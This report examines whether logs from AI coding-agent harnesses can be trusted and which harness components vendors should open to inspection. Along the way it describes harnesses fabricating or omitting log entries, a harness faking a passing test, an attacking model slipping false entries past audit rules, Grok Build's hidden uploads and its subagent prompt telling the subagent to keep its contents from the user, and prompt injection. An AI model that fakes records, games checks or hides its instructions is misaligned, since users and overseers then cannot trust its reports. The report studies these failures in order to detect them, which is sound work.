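A readable log helps only if it is true, which is hard to judge from the log alone. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

A common suggestion is to add a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so that changing an entry later breaks the chain. The researchers added one to Aider and then made Aider write false entries. In 14 runs, Aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the false entries after Aider wrote them.

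Careful reading didn't solve the problem either. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 logs, then gave the altered and original versions to AI and human readers.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Original logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Newer models may do better, but a reader with only one coherent account has nothing to compare it with. The researchers therefore used a separate program to keep a second record outside the harness. It logged every request to the model, every reply, every process that started and every file that changed. Comparing the two records revealed events missing from the harness's log, as well as entries that were probably fabricated because nothing in the outside record matched them.

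In the most careful test, the researchers set the comparison rules before running it. The method caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The model provider's own copies of all 708 requests matched the outside record exactly.

Recording both the model traffic and the processes mattered. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test to a pass before either the model or the log received the result, so the record of model traffic contained the false pass too. But the outside record also included the test's exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure, which revealed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

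When an attacking model was given the comparison rules, it got false entries past those rules by reusing genuine sentences from the log, and the researchers had to add a stricter rule. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the five harnesses tested did not include Codex or Claude Code. The method also assumes that whoever runs the outside recorder is honest, which is easier to accept when that person is the user.

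A user could build something similar from the decrypting proxy and operating-system trace described earlier. Codex's built-in log export is no substitute because Codex writes both the local log and the exported copy, although the exported copy would be safe from later edits on the laptop.

A second record also can't restore the missing instruction in Codex, because it would contain the same ciphertext as the log. It could show that the main agent sent the subagent a message at a particular time and that Codex passed it on unchanged, but the user still couldn't tell which file the message named.

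The same difficulty would arise with records designed for several agents. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) tests a system in which agents pass tasks to one another and leave a signed trace. Checking the full trace added almost no overhead, and an AI auditor that read it identified the responsible agents with near-perfect recall, even for attacks the agents hadn't noticed. But if the instructions were encrypted, the signatures would still show who sent each message, while the auditor would have much less evidence of whether the sender had asked for something harmful.

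Readable records are a security risk because they can contain passwords, private code and customers' data. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends explicit rules on how long to keep them and who may read them. The risk is a reason for users to protect their logs and eventually delete them, but it doesn't require the vendor to hold the only key.

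## Which components must be open to inspection, and the objections

A second record of a session, a wire capture or an independent rebuild can expose a fault in a harness, but most users will never make any of them. They rely on the harness instead. The argument that vendors should open parts of it to inspection has four premises:

1. Users bear the consequences of what an agent does on their machines, and they have a right to check it.
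2. Checking relies on some components working correctly.
3. Relying on a component is justified only if the user, or someone the user chooses, can examine it.
4. For some of these components, no outside test is enough.

If all four premises are true, users or people they choose must be able to inspect the components in premise 4. Inspecting a component means reading its code and confirming that this is the code that runs. It doesn't include a right to change or resell the code, so a vendor could publish its source under a restrictive licence and still meet this requirement.

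### The right to check

A critic of the first premise could point out that nobody has to install Claude Code, and that people who install it accept terms that reserve Anthropic's rights in the code. Anyone who dislikes those terms can choose an open harness.

This is a fair answer to someone who demands the source code, but premise 1 claims only a right to check what a program does on the user's own machine. Choosing between products also protects people only against risks they know about, and most Grok Build users didn't know about the uploads. The premise does need adjusting for the workplace, where the right to check belongs largely to the employer, who usually owns the machine and bears most of the loss.

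European law already protects a similar right. The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009) lets anyone with a right to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works while running it normally, and it voids any contract term that forbids this. Recording an installed harness's traffic seems to fit this description, since the user only runs the program and watches what it sends.

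The directive is much stricter about decompiling, which means turning a compiled program back into something like source code. A user may decompile a program without permission if this is indispensable for making another program work with it. They may decompile only the parts they need, can't use what they learn for any other purpose, and can't share it unless the other program requires it. A developer could rely on this rule to build a compatible log reader, but not to publish a report on hidden uploads.

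In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a second reason for decompiling, in *Top System v Belgian State*. IPPT's *The lawful purchaser of a computer program may decompile that program* (2022) explains that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, even if that means disabling a function. According to the law firm Wiggin, a contract can regulate how the purchaser does this but can't ban it, and the purchaser can't use the result for anything else. Someone who wanted to remove Grok Build's upload function might have relied on this ruling, but Grok Build's developer could have replied that the function was working as intended and so was not an error.

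In the United States, the main obstacle is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions for three years at a time. The current set, which the U.S. Copyright Office recommended in October 2024, includes one for good-faith security research. A researcher may break a lock on a program that runs on a lawfully acquired device, solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must work in a setting designed to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to improve security.

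This would cover someone who unpacks an encrypted harness on their own laptop to look for a vulnerability. It less clearly covers someone who only wants to know what the vendor collects. The exemption also doesn't protect against liability under other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and unlike the EU directive, it doesn't cancel contract terms.

The Office rejected a related exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of generative AI, such as studies of biased or harmful output. It found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, so lifting the ban on breaking digital locks wouldn't have helped. Likewise, a researcher can take apart an agent harness on a laptop but has no access to the program on the vendor's server.

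The security exemption will probably continue. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### What vendors have to disclose

These laws allow inspection but don't require vendors to disclose anything. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) does require limited disclosure. It applies to software that companies supply commercially in the EU, including free programs that they use to earn money from other services. It probably covers Codex, since people who use Codex pay OpenAI for models, but probably not a research harness that earns no money, such as Mini-SWE-Agent.

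The first duty that matters here took effect on 11 September 2026 and also covers products already on the market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), a draft of supplementary rules, describes it as a duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through a single platform. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers will have to:

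- publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed, including their severity and what users should do
- process only the data that the product needs for its intended purpose
- protect programs and settings against changes the user hasn't authorised
- record relevant internal activity, such as access to data, unless the user opts out
- draw up a list of the product's main software components

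The rule on data would be hard to reconcile with a harness that uploads a project's whole history when the user has only asked it to reply "OK". The rule on unauthorised changes might restrict remote flags that loosen permissions, but no court can test that reading before the rule applies. Other duties are weaker than they sound. Users will receive the component list only if the manufacturer decides to share it. The wording on activity records also leaves unclear whether users must be able to read them, and therefore whether encrypted subagent messages would comply.

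The Act supports premise 1 but falls well short of supporting the argument's conclusion, because it does not require vendors to publish source code.

### Checking the work instead of the harness

The second premise is open to question because users can often check the agent's work with other tools instead of relying on the harness. For example, after an agent repairs a failing test, the user can run `git diff` to see which lines the agent changed in the files Git tracks, then run the test again in their own terminal.

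This is a good way to check edits to a project, and many programmers already do it. It doesn't show what data left the machine or what happened to files elsewhere on the disk. The user still relies on Git and the operating system, and a command that ran without a sandbox could have tampered with Git. So premise 2 is true, but users have some choice about which components they rely on. The argument for inspection applies only to the components they can't replace with something they trust more.

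### Trust without inspection

Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. People take medicines and board planes without examining either, because contracts, liability and professional inspectors give the makers good reasons to be careful. Similarly, a harness vendor that breaks a promise not to copy its customers' code risks lawsuits and lost business.

These incentives work best against failures that someone discovers. Nobody could have held the company responsible for Grok Build's uploads before cereblab recorded them, so accountability depended on an outsider inspecting what the program did. A customer may also have to prove that the failure caused the loss. If a thief uses a leaked SSH key eight months later, the customer will find it very hard to trace the theft to one upload.

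Private audits are a better substitute, and premise 3 already allows them if the user chooses the auditor. An audit provides weaker evidence if the vendor chooses the auditor, pays them and can prevent them from publishing. Audits also go out of date quickly. At the pace of Claude Code's releases this autumn, a yearly audit would examine about one release in two hundred. An auditor who automatically rebuilt and compared every release would do much better.

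The words "only if" therefore make the premise too strong. A large company with a negotiated contract and the money to enforce it can reasonably rely on some code that no outsider has read. The premise would be more defensible if it allowed this when a failure would probably be discovered and the vendor would have to pay for it. Secret copying of data is unlikely to be discovered, so an independent person still needs to be able to inspect any component that could do it.

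### Who would read 900,000 lines

Even if vendors publish everything, very few users will read a program the size of Codex or Grok Build, so the right to inspect it might seem worthless.

But one competent reader can warn everyone else, as cereblab did with a capture of network traffic. AI models have also made reading code much cheaper. If a line of code averages ten tokens, the units in which models process text, Grok Build's 844,530 lines come to about 8.4 million tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a model could read it all once for about $42, and for later releases it would need to read only the changes.

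Willison used Claude Code to read Grok Build and found the remains of the upload feature. Willison also found that the prompt for subagents includes an instruction not to reveal its contents to the user, while the main agent's prompt has no such instruction. A user who only asked a subagent about its instructions might never have learned this.

A model reviewing the code can still miss behaviour that depends on several distant files, because it has to read a program this large in pieces. A dishonest vendor could also plant comments designed to mislead the model. A user who asks Claude to review Claude Code is relying on Anthropic for both the program and the review, so a model from another company would be a better choice.

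### What outside tests can't rule out

Premise 4 is false for most of what the write policy requires, because a virtual machine can enforce those limits whatever the harness does.

Users need access to the harness's source code to check what it can send to the model's server, since they can't block that server without stopping the agent. Suppose a harness contains a function that adds an unread file to the next model request, but only after the server sends a secret 64-bit code. There are about 18 billion billion possible codes, so a tester would almost certainly never trigger the function by guessing. A recording of the network traffic would include the file only if the server sent the code during that session. But anyone who reads the source can find the function and see what it does, even if it has never run.

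As with remote flags, source code can't show what the server sent to a particular user. A vendor could also disguise the function as an ordinary bug. Source code alone therefore isn't always enough, and inspection works best when combined with testing.

The argument may also justify more inspection than its supporters want. No outside test can establish what the vendor's server does with conversations either, so by the same reasoning users should be able to inspect the server too. This seems right in principle, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows it is partly feasible. But opening a server to inspection is much harder than publishing a program already on the user's disk, so for now most people will have to rely on contracts and audits.

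### What openness costs vendors

Publishing the code helps attackers find gaps in the permission checks. It also helps defenders, but they have to find every serious gap, while an attacker needs only one. For Claude Code, secrecy now provides little protection, since thousands of copies of the March source are circulating and models can help attackers analyse newer releases. A vendor can also reduce the risk by waiting to publish the source code of a security fix until users have had time to install it. The European Union allows a similar delay for information about fixed vulnerabilities.

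Some of the danger comes from accepting files and messages from strangers, not from publishing code. The possible attack on Codex's build process started with a public bug report. A vendor can publish its source without accepting outside contributions, as SpaceXAI does with Grok Build.

Competitors will also copy published code. Grok Build contains tools from both Codex and OpenCode, apparently in line with their licences. OpenAI still promotes Codex as a base for other companies' products. *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026) tells developers they can inspect and adapt the layer between their application and the model.

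Bonamy and Choi also provide evidence that harness techniques are valuable. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles, keeping the model's earlier reasoning and compressing its context raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. However, they say that model access and managed services remain separate from the open code, and Codex's compression of long conversations runs on OpenAI's server. OpenAI can therefore publish the code that runs on the user's machine while keeping some of its most useful techniques private. A company that mainly sells a harness would have more to lose by publishing its code.

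### Rules that users shouldn't be able to remove

The harness can also enforce the vendor's rules. It may check a web address against a blocklist, tell the model to refuse certain requests or help the server detect unofficial programs. A vendor might reasonably worry that people who can read these measures will learn to get around them.

A user who controls the computer can often remove a rule from the harness without having the source code, and reading a rule doesn't remove it. Anthropic itself says that its employer controls are not a security boundary. It also sells access to Claude through other companies' harnesses, which may contain none of Claude Code's checks. Rules that must hold, such as those against helping with serious cyberattacks, therefore belong on the server, where neither a modified harness nor a different one can remove them.

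This doesn't resolve every case. A fake tool definition meant to catch someone copying the model's behaviour works only if that person can't recognise it. A vendor could disclose that such a measure exists and what data it sends without explaining exactly how it works. Some users will accept this, but others will object to any secret rule in a program that can read their files.

### Open agents can still be dangerous

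OpenClaw's source is public, but that doesn't make it safe to use. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) quotes a technology survey that names OpenClaw among "permission hungry" agents, which need broad access to private data, outside communication and real systems to be useful. These agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model mistakes planted instructions for the user's. The survey describes this as an unsolved problem. Publishing the harness's source doesn't solve it, because the weakness is in how models treat text.

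Public code also didn't prevent the tampered releases of Amazon Q and Cline, though it gave investigators something to compare them with.

All of this is consistent with the argument for inspection, which is that users need to be able to examine what they rely on, not that anything they can examine is safe. A reader of OpenClaw's code may well conclude that it needs too much access. Inspection also matters more for agents of this kind, because it is hard to confine a program whose purpose is to read the user's email and act on their accounts.

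### The least that suffices for each component

Parts of a harness differ in the kind of openness they need. The table lists the minimum a careful user would need to rely on each part for the write, file and log policies. It assumes the user runs the harness in a virtual machine that can reach only the project folder, with a proxy that blocks unapproved sites. "Source" includes a reproducible build, unless users compile the program themselves.

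| Component | Least that suffices | Where reasonable people differ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt assembly | Source | Some would accept a published list of data sent and regular wire captures |
| Network client | Source and a published list of data sent | Some would accept the list and regular wire captures without the source |
| Permission rules | Outside confinement alone for limits on whole folders and sites; source for finer limits | Whether users need the finer limits |
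| Sandbox launcher | Outside confinement alone | Little disagreement |
| Extensions | Outside confinement alone | Whether extensions should also run apart from the harness |
| Tool dispatcher and log writer | A readable log, plus a second record from outside the harness | Whether ordinary users can keep a second record; if not, they need source |
| Settings loader | A readable log of the settings in force and where each came from | Whether to trust the loader's own report without source |
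| Screen display | A readable log of what the user approved and what ran | Whether a log is enough for approvals that nobody can undo |
| Remote flags | Visible flag values for each session, with source for any flag that affects permissions or data | Whether vendors may hide flags that guard against misuse |
| Updater | A reproducible build of each release and a way to refuse updates | Whether an independent auditor could do the rebuilding privately |
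| Misuse checks | A published list of data they send | Whether the rules themselves may stay secret |
| Vendor's server | A published list of what it adds to prompts and what it keeps, with a contract or audit | Whether users should demand server software they can inspect |

Users who don't confine the harness to a virtual machine also need the source code for the permission rules, sandbox launcher and extensions, because those parts then protect the rest of the disk.

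Users need the source code for prompt assembly and the network client, whatever other precautions they take, because these components choose and send the data that the proxy has to let through. People disagree about this mostly because they disagree about how much a clean wire capture proves. A few captures and the vendor's list may satisfy someone who considers deliberate concealment very unlikely, but they probably shouldn't satisfy someone whose project contains trade secrets or patients' records.

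Opening only these two parts isn't enough if closed code runs in the same process. A vendor could publish the whole program or use privilege separation to move the sensitive parts into a small, open process with sole access to the network. That process would also have to receive tool results directly. Otherwise, the closed part could send it a file that no tool call had read and label it as the result of a call the model had made. Separating the program this way would let Anthropic keep Claude Code's interface and many of its features private, but it would take considerable engineering work.

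### Whether a vendor-neutral harness performs worse

Users who can't get these minimums from one vendor can switch to a harness that offers more of them. Switching would be a bad choice if the agent then solved far fewer problems. Many people assume this would happen because vendors adapt their harnesses to their own models.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested this on 80 programming tasks, 61 from one company's private code and 19 from programming contests held after the models' stated training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task twice with Anthropic's agent toolkit and twice with deepagents, a harness that works with several companies' models. GPT-5.5 did the same with OpenAI's Codex toolkit and deepagents.

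| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the vendor's harness | 48.8% | 55.6% |
| Solved with the neutral harness | 50.0% | 54.4% |
| Vendor's minus neutral, in percentage points (95% interval) | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |
| Cost per solved task, vendor's harness | $3.10 | $2.88 |
| Cost per solved task, neutral harness | $5.07 | $3.39 |
| Neutral cost divided by vendor's (95% interval) | 1.63 (1.29 to 2.09) | 1.18 (1.05 to 1.33) |

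Neither harness clearly solved more tasks, but the intervals are too wide to show that they perform equally well. The tasks were also not typical, because Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 on which the two vendors' systems had disagreed in an earlier round. These made up 30% of the test instead of about 9%.

The average for Opus 4.8 may also obscure a difference between kinds of tasks. With Anthropic's harness, the solve rate was 9.0 points lower on the company's tasks but 23.7 points higher on the contest tasks. A statistical test suggests that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results and recommends a new experiment to test the finding.

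The neutral harness was slower. With Opus 4.8, it reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, compared with one for Anthropic's harness. In 11 of those 32 runs, it had already produced a correct solution but hadn't stopped.

The costs in the table come from recorded usage at list prices. Anthropic's toolkit reported higher costs for its runs, which would reduce the ratio for Opus 4.8 to 1.34. Another 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage record, and about $288 of the bill remained unexplained. Depending on which harness incurred that amount, the neutral one could have cost from 0.68 to 2.29 times as much per solved task, so it is uncertain which harness was cheaper with Opus 4.8. The figures for GPT-5.5 are more reliable because recorded usage matched the bill to within 4%.

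In a later study, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven newer models with Claude Code itself and two open harnesses, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode. They also repeated runs without changing anything, to measure how much results vary by chance. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as repeating a run. Switching models changed 26%.

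Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in each of three runs with Claude Code, 37 with Mini-SWE-Agent and 38 with OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, Claude Code led both open harnesses by about two points, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If Anthropic's harness gives this model an advantage, it is probably small.

Some pairings of harness and model did affect results. With one Qwen model, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two harnesses, apparently in part because it didn't continue answers that reached a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat Mini-SWE-Agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Costs differed by less than 10% between harnesses with Opus 5.5, but Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode with GLM-5.3-Flash. A user considering switching harnesses should test with the model they plan to use.

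One harness can also be harder to supervise than another that solves as many tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the number of tokens per solved task varied 40-fold between harnesses. OpenCode did nothing in about two turns per task, and a careful user has to read those turns to confirm that they were harmless.

Solve rates also do not measure how well a harness protects its user. Arjmandi switched off the vendors' approval and sandbox features so that every harness ran under the same conditions. Someone who moves from Codex to a neutral harness may solve as many tasks but lose a sandbox that was on by default, and would then need to set one up outside the harness.
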